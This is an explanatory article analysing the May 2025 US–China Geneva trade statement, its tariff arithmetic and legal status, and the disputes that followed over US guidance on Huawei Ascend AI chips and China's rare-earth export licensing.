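# The May 2025 US–China Geneva trade statement and the dispute over AI-chip controls

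## What the Geneva statement committed each side to do

On 12 May 2025, the United States and China published a joint statement on trade after two days of talks in Geneva. Both governments agreed to cut the tariffs they had placed on each other's goods in April, and China also agreed to suspend or remove its other retaliatory measures. On 13 May, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using certain Chinese AI chips risked breaking US law. China came to treat this warning as a breach of the agreement. By the end of the month, the US government was accusing China of holding back rare earth exports. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *London Calling*, attributed the dispute to "differing understandings" of what each side had pledged.

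### Export licences, rare earths and Ascend chips

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. Officials decide on each application, so a government can increase or reduce exports without changing the rule, by approving licences quickly, slowly or not at all.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In China, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) does the same job and issues export licences. It also speaks for the government on trade, so it is the ministry that publicly accuses the United States of breaking its commitments.

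Rare earths are 17 metallic elements used in small amounts in magnets, lasers, lamps and electronics. Their most important use is in permanent magnets for electric motors, including those in cars, aircraft and weapons. A little dysprosium or terbium keeps these magnets strong when they get hot. China refines most of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, the Chinese government issued MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), which immediately required a licence to export seven of the elements: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement covers raw metals, oxides, alloys and some magnet materials. MOFCOM cited national security and non-proliferation. The announcement contains no reference to the United States or tariffs.

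Ascend is a brand of AI processors designed by the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company Huawei. Data centres use them to train and run AI models. They are the best-known Chinese alternative to chips from the US company Nvidia, and US export controls kept Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China. The BIS document of 13 May (the Ascend guidance) covered three Ascend processors by name: the 910B, 910C and 910D.

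### The tariffs of April 2025

On 2 April President Donald Trump declared a national emergency over the US trade deficit and imposed what he called "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. Nearly every country faced a baseline of 10 percent, while China's rate was 34 percent. Trump had reserved the power to raise the duties on any country that retaliated. After China retaliated, he used that power twice, raising its rate to 84 and then 125 percent, according to Global Trade Alert, a project that logs trade measures. China matched each increase.

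| Date of announcement (2025) | Measure | US "reciprocal" rate on Chinese goods | Chinese matching rate on US goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | US Executive Order 14257 | 34% | none |
| 4 April | Chinese tariff Announcement No. 4 | 34% | 34% |
| 8 April | US Executive Order 14259 | 84% | 34% |
| 9 April | Chinese Announcement No. 5, then US Executive Order 14266 | 125% | 84% |
| 11 April | Chinese Announcement No. 6 | 125% | 125% |

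Chinese goods were by then already subject to a separate 20 percent duty, which Trump had imposed in February and March over the flow of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and the chemicals used to make it into the United States. That brought the new duties of 2025 to 145 percent. *US and China Announce Initial Trade Deal* (2025), a client note from the consultancy McLarty Associates, describes the result as "a near-embargo of trade".

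### The text, part by part

The English text in the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025) is well under a page and a half long. The version published by Xinhua, China's state news agency, as *Joint Statement on China-U.S. Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025) matches it except that China comes first in the opening line. Xinhua presents its version as a translation, and the statement has no clause on whether the English or the Chinese wording prevails.

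In the preamble, the two governments recognise the importance of their trade relationship, say they believe more talks could address each side's concerns, and declare that they will proceed in a spirit of openness, steady communication, cooperation and "mutual respect". The preamble does not require any specific action, but it is the only part of the document broad enough to apply to conduct other than tariffs, Chinese countermeasures and the holding of talks.

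The statement committed both sides to act by 14 May. The United States agreed to suspend 24 percentage points of the 34 percent tariff of 2 April for an initial 90 days, while keeping the other 10, and to remove the increases of 8 and 9 April. China agreed to do the same with its own three tariff announcements, and also to take the administrative steps needed to suspend or remove its non-tariff countermeasures. The operative text contains no US commitment on any measure other than import duties.

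The last paragraph provides for "a mechanism to continue discussions about economic and trade relations". It names Vice Premier He Lifeng to represent China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer to represent the United States. They may meet alternately in China and the United States, or in a third country, and lower-ranking officials may consult "as required". The statement sets no agenda, and the law firm White & Case (2025) pointed out that it leaves open what the talks were meant to achieve and what would happen when the 90 days ran out.

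### The tariff arithmetic

The last two American increases had added 50 and 41 points, and the statement removed both. The original 34 points it split in two:

- 125 − 91 (removed) − 24 (suspended for 90 days) = 10 percent.
- 10 + 20 (the fentanyl duty, which Geneva left alone) = 30 percent.

The new US duties on Chinese goods fell from 145 to 30 percent, and China's fell from 125 to 10 percent (125 − 91 − 24). The White House put the cut at "115%" on each side in a fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025), but that figure is in percentage points. The new duties paid by an importer of Chinese goods fell by about 79 percent.

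For a shipment with a customs value of 1 million dollars, the duties imposed since the start of 2025 worked out as follows.

| Shipment worth $1,000,000 | Before 14 May | From 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese goods entering the US: "reciprocal" duty | $1,250,000 | $100,000 |
| Chinese goods entering the US: fentanyl duty | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| **Chinese goods entering the US: total** | **$1,450,000** | **$300,000** |
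| **Most US goods entering China: total** | **$1,250,000** | **$100,000** |
| US coal or liquefied natural gas entering China: total | $1,400,000 | $250,000 |

The table includes a row for coal and gas because the usual comparison, in which US tariffs fell from 145 to 30 percent and Chinese tariffs from 125 to 10 percent, understates China's tariffs on some American goods. *U.S.-China mutual tariff rates after the trade talks*, a Chinese commentary from Geopolitechs, explains that the American totals include the fentanyl duty, while the Chinese totals leave out the duties China imposed in response. In February and March, China had added 10 or 15 percent to its tariffs on selected American products, including coal, gas, chicken, wheat and soybeans, and it kept those duties after Geneva.

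The 24 suspended points were the part each side could still lose. Had the 90 days ended in mid-August without an extension, the importer of the Chinese shipment would have owed another $240,000. (The governments did extend the period, more than once.)

Older duties also applied. The United States kept its ordinary tariffs and the "Section 301" duties it had imposed on Chinese goods since 2018 over trade practices it considered unfair. Geopolitechs puts the average Section 301 duty at about 19 percent, which would add $190,000 to the bill for the example shipment both before and after Geneva. Steel, aluminium and cars were exempt from the April tariff but had their own "Section 232" duties, which rest on national security grounds. China kept the duties it had imposed in response to Section 301. Counting all duties, the economist Ning Jingxin calculated a simple average of 53.07 percent on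 Chinese goods entering the United States and 32.94 percent on American goods entering China, as reported by Geopolitechs. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, gives an average US rate of 46 percent, down from over 100. Such averages vary with how the analyst weights the products, so they show the size of the fall more reliably than the exact level.

Both governments carried out the tariff cuts on time, and the later accusations were about other issues. Trump signed the American order on 12 May, and China's Customs Tariff Commission announced its reduction the next day (Xinhua, *China to adjust tariffs on imported U.S. products on Wednesday*, 2025).

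### The clause on non-tariff countermeasures

China's extra obligation applies to non-tariff countermeasures "taken against the United States since April 2, 2025". Almost every word of that leaves something open.

The start date is the clearest part of the clause. It excludes earlier retaliation, such as the export controls on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium that China announced on 4 February in response to the fentanyl duty. But "countermeasures" is undefined, and the clause provides no test for measures whose timing suggests retaliation but which the government justified on other grounds. It is also unclear whether a measure that applies to buyers in every country is "against the United States". "Suspend or remove" leaves the choice to China, which could later reinstate a suspended measure. The deadline is ambiguous too, because adopting the necessary administrative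 measures by 14 May could mean completing the suspension or removal by then or only starting it.

McLarty Associates drew up a list of measures that the clause might cover, with the warning that China had not clarified its scope. Apart from rare-earth licensing, the list included:

- export controls aimed at 16 US firms, and the addition of 11 US defence companies to the Unreliable Entity List, a Chinese blacklist of foreign businesses (both 4 April)
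- trade investigations into imported X-ray tubes for medical scanners, and an antitrust investigation of a US chemical company, which White & Case identify as DuPont's Chinese business (4 April)
- a halt to poultry and sorghum imports from particular US suppliers (4 April)
- a cut in the number of American films shown in China (10 April)
- a reported order to Chinese airlines to stop acquiring Boeing aircraft (11 April).

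The Chinese agencies responsible had not publicly described most of these measures as a response to the US tariffs. McLarty Associates thought this gave them some discretion over what to undo, and that Beijing might deliberately stay vague to keep leverage for the next round. According to White & Case, on 14 May MOFCOM suspended for 90 days the April additions to the Unreliable Entity List and to its export control list of named companies. The American complaint came to centre on whether the clause also covered rare-earth licensing.

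The joint statement does not contain the words "rare earth", "semiconductor" or "export control". It also has no procedure for deciding whether a side has complied, no reporting duty, no panel and no agreed remedy. A government that thought the other had broken its commitments could raise the matter in the new talks or retaliate.

### Is the statement legally binding?

The State Department's criteria for international agreements appear in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023). A document qualifies only if the parties intend it to be legally binding, rather than to carry only political or moral weight, and its title does not decide the question. The criteria also call for specific language with objective standards for judging performance. Officials may treat the absence of customary features, such as signatures and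 entry-into-force dates, as evidence that the parties did not intend to be legally bound.

The Geneva text gives mixed evidence about its legal status. The governments "commit" to act, and the tariff paragraphs are exact enough for customs officers to check. But the published versions carry no signatures or final clauses, and the countermeasures clause sets no objective standard of performance. No State Department ruling on the statement's status appears to be public. Judging by its form, it looks more like a political commitment than a treaty-like one. Such instruments are common, and the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) describes them as prominent tools of modern US diplomacy.

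The American tariff cut also did not depend on the statement for its legal force. Trump made the cut by executive order, *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates to Reflect Discussions*, using powers he already claimed under US emergency law. The order justifies the lower duties by describing China's participation in the discussions as a "significant step", and does not make them conditional on China lifting any particular countermeasure.

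The promises still mattered. When the two governments met again in Stockholm that summer, they recalled "the commitments under the Geneva Joint Statement", according to the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025). But when either side accused the other of a violation, it was most likely alleging a broken political promise.

### Why China speaks of a "consensus"

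Chinese officials began to use the word "consensus" before the joint statement came out on 12 May. On the evening of 11 May, He Lifeng told reporters in Geneva that the meeting had "reached important consensus", according to Pekingnology's *Transcript of Chinese Govt Press Conference in Geneva on Trade Talk*. In Chinese official usage, a consensus (*gongshi*) is any shared understanding, written or not. At the same briefing, he also used the word for what Trump and President Xi Jinping had settled in a telephone call on 17 January.

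Chinese officials have used "consensus" both narrowly, for what the joint statement contains, and more widely, for agreements reached in Geneva outside it. On 12 May a MOFCOM spokesperson referred to the many consensuses "in the joint statement", as CCTV+'s *China-US joint statement important step toward resolving differences* (2025) reported. On 15 May, at its regular press conference, MOFCOM (2025) listed "a series of important consensus" and the joint statement as separate results of the meeting, and committed to continuing talks on the basis of "the consensus reached in Geneva".

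The wide sense matters because the American commitments in the text concern only tariffs. A Chinese complaint about chips must rest on either the preamble or an unwritten understanding that the two sides reached at the talks. Neither government has published a record of such an understanding. When a reporter asked about the outcome on 11 May, He Lifeng said the next day's joint statement would reflect it.

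The US government also claimed more than the joint statement contains. The statement does not mention fentanyl, but the White House announced in its fact sheet that both countries would take "aggressive actions" against the fentanyl trade. *Art of the Deal* (2025), a White House press release of the same day, quotes Greer as saying that the two sides had agreed to work together on the problem.

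## Did the US guidance on Huawei chips break the consensus?

China's first complaint after Geneva was about the Ascend guidance. This three-page document, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10* (2025), explains how BIS applies existing rules to advanced AI chips from companies headquartered in China. It is not a regulation. Its warning extends to users outside the United States.

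### How the guidance works

The reasoning behind the warning has four steps.

1. The chip is in export category 3A090, which covers high-performance processors of the kind used for AI. BIS has controlled exports of such chips since October 2022.
2. US law probably applies to the chip, even if a factory outside the United States made it. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. BIS considers it likely that Chinese firms design these chips with US software or technology, that the factories use equipment derived from it, or both.
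3. Someone therefore probably needed a US licence while making the chip. The designer has to send design files to the factory, and the factory has to send the finished chips back to the designer or on to a seller. According to BIS, both transfers probably required a licence, including when they took place entirely within China. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List, a BIS blacklist of foreign organisations, could also create a licence requirement.
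4. If nobody obtained the licence, General Prohibition 10 applies to people who handle the chip later. It forbids buying, selling, financing, storing, transporting, using or servicing an item with knowledge that an export violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it.

A data-centre operator in another country would rarely know how Huawei's suppliers obtained their tools. But "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS stated in the guidance that there is "a high probability" that these chips needed a licence. Companies given this notice can no longer easily plead ignorance, so the guidance itself raised the legal risk of using the chips. Lichtenbaum (2025), a lawyer who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, concluded in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that BIS had "effectively ensured" that users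 would meet the knowledge requirement.

He traced the method to the war in Ukraine. BIS had previously applied General Prohibition 10 mostly to companies that disclosed their own violations. In 2022 it began publishing a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia or Belarus in apparent breach of US controls, which notified every maintenance firm and fuel supplier of the suspected violations. The chip guidance follows the same logic with less specific evidence. BIS listed individual aircraft because of particular flights, but it presumed a violation across a whole category of chips because of how companies generally make them, without giving evidence about the production of any particular Ascend model. The guidance calls its list of three Ascend processors illustrative, so the presumption also covers other Chinese chips above the same performance threshold.

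A company can rebut the presumption. The guidance advises buyers to confirm with their supplier that BIS authorised both the transfer of the design to the factory and the transfer of the finished chip. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) warned that this would be difficult in practice. BIS does not generally grant licences for 3A090 chips bound for China, so the paperwork would rarely exist.

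The possible penalties include imprisonment, fines and the loss of export privileges. Senior Commerce officials had recently said they wanted much heavier penalties for export violations, particularly those involving China, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). BIS made one exception, saying it would not act against anyone who obtained a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities, for example by taking it apart.

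### Example: a data centre in Malaysia

On 19 May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that Ascend chips would power a national AI programme. *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* (Lim, 2025) reported that the minister's office later retracted the remarks and that Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in the country. The episode shows the kind of buyer the guidance could affect.

Suppose a Malaysian company with no American owners or customers wants to order servers containing the Ascend 910C. The company took no part in the suspected violations, which happened in China when the design went to the factory and the chips came back. But General Prohibition 10 covers ordering, storing and running the servers, and since 13 May the company has had notice that the licences for those two transfers were probably missing. It would need to ask its supplier for proof of both licences. Without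 that proof, it would have to cancel the order, apply to BIS for a waiver or accept the risk of enforcement. On the law firm Hughes Hubbard's (2025) reading, if the company were already running the chips, it would have to stop until the supplier confirmed that BIS had authorised them.

The company's bank and contractors would also be at risk, because the rule covers financing and servicing. Lichtenbaum reported that BIS officials went further in talks with industry groups. They said that a software update could count as servicing if the software supported the chip, and that a firm could be liable for supplying any part that someone else would build into an Ascend server. He found the legal basis for liability over other parts unclear, since their supplier is arguably neither using nor servicing the chip.

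The most serious threat to a foreign company may be losing its export privileges, which could cut it off from American hardware, including Nvidia's chips. The same analysis would apply to a Chinese company that bought Ascend chips for a data centre in Shenzhen, because the guidance has no exception for use inside China.

### The two press releases

BIS announced the guidance alongside its decision to drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on exports of AI chips to most of the world. It published two versions of the press release. In the first, dated 12 May, BIS said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. The replacement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), is dated 13 May and refers instead to "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips. BIS may have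 posted the replacement after 13 May, since a reporter was still quoting the first version to MOFCOM on 15 May and Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted the update on 16 May.

The wording matters because using a chip breaks General Prohibition 10 only if there was an earlier violation and the user had the required knowledge. The first press release presented a violation as certain, while the guidance presented it as probable. Bloomberg's *China Accuses US of Undermining Trade Talks With Warnings Against Huawei Chips* pointed out that the guidance already used the word "risks". BIS had changed its press release to match the guidance, which still addressed companies "in the United States and abroad".

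The file name of the first release begins with "05.07", which is only a hint but may mean that officials started drafting it on 7 May, three days before the talks opened. If so, the guidance was not a reaction to anything that happened in Geneva. An early draft would also raise the question of whether the American negotiators told their counterparts what was coming. There is no public record that they did.

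The AI Diffusion Rule may also explain the timing. Companies were due to start complying with it on 15 May, so BIS had a reason to announce the rule's withdrawal that week. But the deadline did not require BIS to issue the Ascend guidance at the same time.

### China's case

Timing is central to the Chinese complaint. Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese business news outlet, wrote that the US had followed the Geneva tariff cuts with "a cascade of targeted measures", beginning with the chip guidance one day after the joint statement.

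MOFCOM's first public response was more limited. At its press conference on 15 May, the spokesperson called the American announcement "unilateral coercion" and said that it restricted Chinese chips on baseless pretexts and would harm "long-term, mutually beneficial, and sustainable cooperation" between the two countries' businesses. The preamble to the joint statement describes the trade relationship with the same adjectives, so the spokesperson was probably echoing it deliberately. But the spokesperson did not say that the United States had breached anything agreed in Geneva, despite referring to the Geneva consensus in other answers that day.

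MOFCOM made that accusation on 19 May. It said it had raised the matter through the new consultation mechanism and told the United States that the guidance "seriously undermined" the consensus, in Bloomberg's translation. *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, gives the phrase as "seriously violated" and reports that China objected after the original announcement of 12 May. China may therefore have alleged a breach in private before it did so in public.

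The ministry also argued that the new press release left the substance unchanged, and that the United States was trying to interfere with how Chinese firms used Chinese chips inside China. The guidance supports both points, because BIS had reworded only the press release and claimed authority even over the transfer of design files between two companies in China. CSIS likewise described the guidance as applying to Huawei's sales within China.

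On 21 May MOFCOM accused the United States of attempting a "global ban" on advanced Chinese chips and of depriving other countries of their right to develop AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025). The ministry also threatened legal consequences for anyone who implemented or helped implement the American measures. *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (Wang, 2025) reported that the ministry cited the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

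Article 12 of that law forbids anyone to implement, or assist in implementing, a foreign government's discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations. Injured parties can sue in Chinese courts, and officials can order a company to change its conduct. If the Malaysian company cancelled its order because of the guidance, Huawei might have grounds to sue it in China. The threat would matter most to a company with staff or assets there. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* notes that neither the law nor its implementing rules define "assist", and that companies have no way to apply for a waiver.

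Enforcement had been rare, however. In the only publicly known case, a Chinese company used the law against a European client that had cited US sanctions in withholding nearly 100 million yuan. The client eventually obtained a US licence and paid.

MOFCOM did not always base its objection on the Geneva consensus. In an answer on 22 May, MOFCOM (2025) said that the chip controls violated international law, without mentioning the consensus. A week later, MOFCOM (2025) again called on the United States to uphold the consensus.

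MOFCOM made the broadest accusation on 2 June, after Trump had accused China of violating the agreement. It listed the chip guidance first among the measures it called discriminatory, followed by the halt to sales of chip-design software and the plan to revoke Chinese students' visas. Fortune (2025) quoted the ministry as saying these practices "seriously violate the consensus" reached in Geneva. The fuller English version in Global Times' *US seriously undermines consensus reached during talks in Geneva* (2025) uses "seriously violate" for the consensus of the 17 January phone call between Trump and Xi, and "severely undermine" for the Geneva consensus. The translations vary too much to draw a conclusion from the choice of verb. But the January call took place before Trump returned to office and almost four months before Geneva, so it cannot show what the negotiators agreed there.

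### The American reply

No US official appears to have answered the Geneva accusation on the record. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about it. Bloomberg also reported that the Chinese negotiator Li Chenggang criticised controls on AI chips at a meeting of Asia-Pacific trade ministers in mid-May. According to an unnamed official who attended, Greer replied that the controls were meant to protect domestic manufacturing capabilities. Even if this account is accurate, Greer defended the policy without addressing what the United States had agreed in Geneva. His televised complaint on 30 May was about Chinese minerals (Ma, 2025, *U.S. trade rep says China still restricts rare earths*).

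The best American reply therefore has to come from the documents, and China has no good answer to it in the operative text. Only China accepted a duty on measures other than tariffs, which suggests that the negotiators knew how to write such a duty when they wanted one. The text also has no standstill clause, which would be a promise not to add restrictions while talks continue. The law firm HSF Kramer noted that the White House fact sheet did not address export controls either.

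The remaining part of the statement is the preamble, which uses the language of mutual respect. An unexpected warning about China's leading AI chip fits poorly with that language. According to the consultancy Trivium China, the Chinese view was that the new controls went against "the spirit" of the talks.

But if the preamble ruled out new restrictions of this kind, it would probably rule out some Chinese measures too. On 18 May, MOFCOM announced final anti-dumping duties of 74.9 percent on copolymer polyoxymethylene, an engineering plastic, from the United States, according to the law firm Freshfields. China could say that it was completing an existing investigation under existing law, but BIS could defend its guidance in much the same way.

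### Was the guidance a new measure?

The defence that BIS was only applying existing rules is partly right. General Prohibition 10, the foreign direct product rule and the controls on 3A090 chips were all in force before Geneva. The law firm WilmerHale noted that BIS had not issued the guidance as a regulation. Another firm, Reed Smith, described it as a warning about chips that expose their users to "significant enforcement risk".

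Other lawyers considered it a ban in practice. Crowell & Moring wrote that it "amounts to prohibitions" on using, selling or financing the three Ascend chips, for Americans and foreigners alike. Freshfields said that BIS was "effectively requiring a license for any use" of the chips. It compared the guidance to an "is informed" letter, which BIS normally sends to an individual company, saying that a particular export needs a licence. Here, BIS had in effect sent one to the whole industry.

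These lawyers largely agree that BIS left the rule unchanged but made violations easier to prove. Before 13 May, a case against the Malaysian company would have required other evidence that it knew of a probable violation. Afterwards, BIS could cite its own notice as evidence. For a company choosing between Huawei and Nvidia, this change is close to a new restriction. HSF Kramer counted the guidance among the steps by which BIS "significantly escalated" the dispute after the joint statement. BIS itself presented the guidance as an additional step, and even the softened press release has the words "Strengthens Chip-Related Export Controls" in its headline.

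China is therefore right that the guidance added to the restrictions on its chips. But adding to them did not breach the published text, which would have allowed even an entirely new export control. Whether the guidance was new matters mainly if the United States also made an unwritten promise of restraint.

### What would show an unwritten promise

The best evidence of a promise would be a record from the talks, such as agreed minutes, a draft containing a standstill clause, or matching notes from the two delegations. An acknowledgement by Bessent or Greer would be nearly as good. A Chinese account of the promise that predates the guidance would also help, because the dispute could have influenced any later account.

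There is no public evidence of a separate US promise on chips. In its statements between 15 May and 2 June, MOFCOM did not specify what the United States had promised about export controls or who had promised it. He Lifeng's remark in Geneva that the joint statement would reflect the outcome also counts against a separate promise. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, an analyst at the Conference Board, a business research group, said in The Japan Times (2025) that the negotiations "didn't really deal with the core issues" behind the competition between the two countries. A promise on chips would also have been a considerable concession, since CSIS notes that the Biden administration often described export controls as "off the table". China would have had good reason to publicise such a change.

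This silence is not conclusive, since the two sides could have agreed to keep an understanding confidential. Alternatively, an American negotiator may have spoken generally about avoiding escalation, which the Chinese delegation took as a commitment but the Americans did not. Such a vague assurance would fit the "differing understandings" that CSIS describes, but it would be hard to show that a notice about existing rules had broken it.

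## Did China withhold rare-earth licences it had promised?

On 30 May, Trump wrote on social media that China had "totally violated" its agreement with the United States. Reuters' *Trump says China has 'totally violated' Geneva deal with US on tariffs* noted that he did not explain how. On CNBC the same day, Greer accused the Chinese of "slow-rolling their compliance" and said that critical minerals were not flowing "as they were supposed to be doing", according to Transport Topics' *Trump Says China Violated Its Trade Agreement With US*.

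### What American officials say China promised

The Wall Street Journal gave the most specific account of a promise. Its unnamed sources said that American negotiators asked He Lifeng to resume rare-earth exports in return for the 90-day tariff truce, and that He Lifeng agreed in the final hours of the talks, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trade Truce Risks Falling Apart Over Rare-Earth Exports* (2025). American officials later said much the same on the record. On 2 June, Deputy Treasury Secretary Michael Faulkender referred to "the obligations that they made in Geneva to unlock those exports", according to Mining Weekly's *China's grip on rare earths gives Xi leverage in US trade duel*. Later that month, Bessent said that magnets had not been flowing "as fast as previously agreed", Global News reported.

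These accounts differ on what China had agreed to do. The Journal reported that China had agreed to resume exports, while an American official told Reuters that it had promised to issue export licences. According to DW, Cory Combs, a supply-chain analyst at Trivium China, said Washington had expected China to drop the licence requirement altogether, which Beijing said it had never agreed to do. China could have resumed exports while keeping the requirement, so a promise to abolish it would have been a much larger concession.

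All of these accounts date from after the dispute began, which is also a weakness of China's claim about chips. But the American account is easier to assess because it includes who made the promise, when, and what he received in return. No Chinese official appears to have confirmed the American account.

### How the licensing works

The licensing requirement of 4 April applies to exports to every country. Chinese exporters must apply to MOFCOM and declare who will use the goods, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. China's regulations on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, give the ministry 45 working days to decide once it accepts an application. Caixin reported in *China Resumes Rare Earth Exports Under Tight Controls as Global Prices Soar* (2025) that each shipment needs its own licence because the metal content varies.

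A magnet factory in Baotou, China, would need three licences to send an American motor manufacturer three shipments of magnets containing dysprosium. If MOFCOM accepted the first application on 7 April, the first working day after the announcement, it would have until the second week of June to decide, allowing for public holidays. The application could therefore still have been pending on 30 May without the ministry missing its deadline.

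Customs inspections can add to the delay. Under MOFCOM's announcement, exporters must state on the customs declaration whether their goods are controlled, and customs officers can hold a shipment while they question the answer. Magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron need a licence only if they contain terbium or dysprosium, but all rare-earth magnets have the same customs code. Waldersee reports in *Chinese customs caution slows some rare earth magnet exports* that officials held back at least two shipments of uncontrolled magnets even after the exporters had supplied documents. The German manufacturer Bosch told her that its suppliers found the licensing process "complex and time-consuming".

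### What China suspended on 14 May

MOFCOM suspended two sets of restrictions on American companies to carry out the Geneva commitments, according to translations of its answers by Geopolitechs:

- Unreliable Entity List: 17 companies, which China had barred from trading with it or making new investments there. The suspension lasted 90 days for the 11 companies added on 4 April, and had no stated end date for the six added on 9 April.
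- Export control list: 28 companies, to which Chinese exporters could not send dual-use goods. The suspension lasted 90 days.

The rare-earth licensing was not among them. Even for the companies on these lists, MOFCOM had only replaced bans with case-by-case approval, so Chinese firms still had to apply for permission to deal with those companies.

The next day, a Reuters reporter asked whether China would soon lift the rare-earth controls. MOFCOM spokesperson He Yongqian replied, "I don't have anything to offer at this moment." She said China had adjusted its non-tariff countermeasures but did not list them. If the ministry had already decided the Geneva clause did not cover rare earths, this would have been an obvious time to say so. Her answer left American companies unsure whether the controls would last.

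### The Chinese reply

China defends the licensing as an ordinary security control. When a CNBC reporter asked on 29 May what would lead China to cancel or suspend it, the MOFCOM spokesperson did not state any conditions and called controls on goods with clear dual uses "an international common practice". According to CSIS, China held that controls aimed at military uses of the minerals were compatible with both international law and the Geneva agreement.

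MOFCOM went further on 2 June, saying it had cancelled or suspended the measures "targeting the US 'reciprocal tariffs'", according to Global Times. The Geneva clause does not mention those tariffs. MOFCOM's wording makes the clause depend on why China acted rather than when. On that reading, a control that China adopted for security reasons falls outside the clause even if it came two days after Trump's tariffs.

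A day later, a reporter asked whether China would ease the controls or process applications faster. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian referred the question to other authorities, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 3, 2025* (2025). But he denied that China had violated the consensus.

### Was the licensing a countermeasure "against the United States"?

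The date of the licensing clearly falls within the clause, but it is less clear whether the licensing was "against the United States". In S&P Global's *China flexes rare earths power as it allows some export permits* (2025), Mahnaz Khan of Silverado Policy Accelerator, an American think tank, said there was "technically a loophole" because China had not directed the controls specifically at the United States. She contrasted them with the bans China announced in December 2024 on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

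The American reading depends on why China introduced the licensing. China announced it on the same day as its 34 percent retaliatory tariff and the first of its April restrictions on American companies. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* describes the licensing as a response to Trump's tariffs. A rule that applies to everyone can still be retaliation, particularly if the government can then decide which customers to supply. The announcement lists many alloys, compounds and customs codes, so officials had probably started work on it before 2 April, but they could have been preparing either a security measure or retaliation they expected to need.

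MOFCOM's other actions weaken one part of the Chinese defence. The ministry cited export-control law when it put the 28 American companies on its export control list, but it suspended those listings to implement the Geneva agreement. A measure can therefore be both an export control and a countermeasure. Unlike the rare-earth licensing, however, the listings applied only to American companies.

A US official with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that the Geneva deal covered only tariffs and Chinese non-tariff countermeasures, not American export controls. This answers China's complaint about chips, but the United States cannot then rely on an unwritten promise about rare earths while dismissing one about chips simply because it is unwritten. The American complaint about rare earths is stronger if the licensing counts as a countermeasure under the published clause.

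The clause can support either reading. China has the better argument on the literal wording, since the licensing applied to all countries, but the United States has the better argument on timing and likely purpose. If He Lifeng did agree to resume exports in exchange for the tariff cuts, that would be good evidence that both delegations understood the clause to include rare earths.

### What the export figures show

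Chinese customs data show how much China exported, but not how many licences MOFCOM approved. SMM's *China's Rare Earth Permanent Magnet Material Imports and Exports* (2025) provides the magnet figures below for March and April, and its *Rare earth permanent magnets' exports in May 2025* (2025) provides those for May and for American purchases in April. The summer figures come from Reuters' *China's exports of rare earth magnets to the US surge* (2025), Mining Weekly's *China's rare earth magnet exports hit six-month high in July* and NTD's *China's Rare Earth Magnet Exports to US Dip as Global Shipments Grow* (2025).

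The American figure for March 2025, about 585 tonnes, is calculated from Reuters' *China's rare earth magnet exports fall 1.6% in March* (2026), which gave shipments of 406 tonnes for March 2026, down 30.6 percent from a year earlier.

The sources for rare earths other than magnets are Zawya (2025), The Standard's *China's rare earth exports jump 23pc in May despite export curbs* (2025) and *China August rare earth exports fall 3.4% on month* (2025). The June figure is the difference between the cumulative totals.

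| 2025 | Rare earths other than magnets, world (tonnes) | Magnets, world (tonnes) | Magnets, US (tonnes) | US magnets as % of March | Other countries' magnets as % of March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,666 | 5,325 | about 585 | 100 | 100 |
| April | 4,785 | 2,627 | 246 | 42 | 50 |
| May | 5,865 | 1,238 | 46 | 8 | 25 |
| June | about 7,742 | 3,188 | 353 | 60 | 60 |
| July | 5,994 | 5,577 | 619 | 106 | 105 |
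| August | 5,792 | 6,146 | 590 | 101 | 117 |

The first column of figures is a poor guide to the dispute because it combines the seven controlled elements with uncontrolled ones such as lanthanum, a cheap material that oil refineries use in large amounts. The total rose in May even though magnet exports fell by more than half. Magnet exports are also a better measure of American needs. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy, the United States imported only trace amounts of dysprosium and terbium before the controls, and bought these elements mainly inside finished products.

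The magnet figures support the American complaint that exports had not recovered. Shipments to the United States fell by 81 percent between April and May, the month of the truce. Ford temporarily closed a Chicago factory that month because it was short of rare-earth components, according to Mining Weekly.

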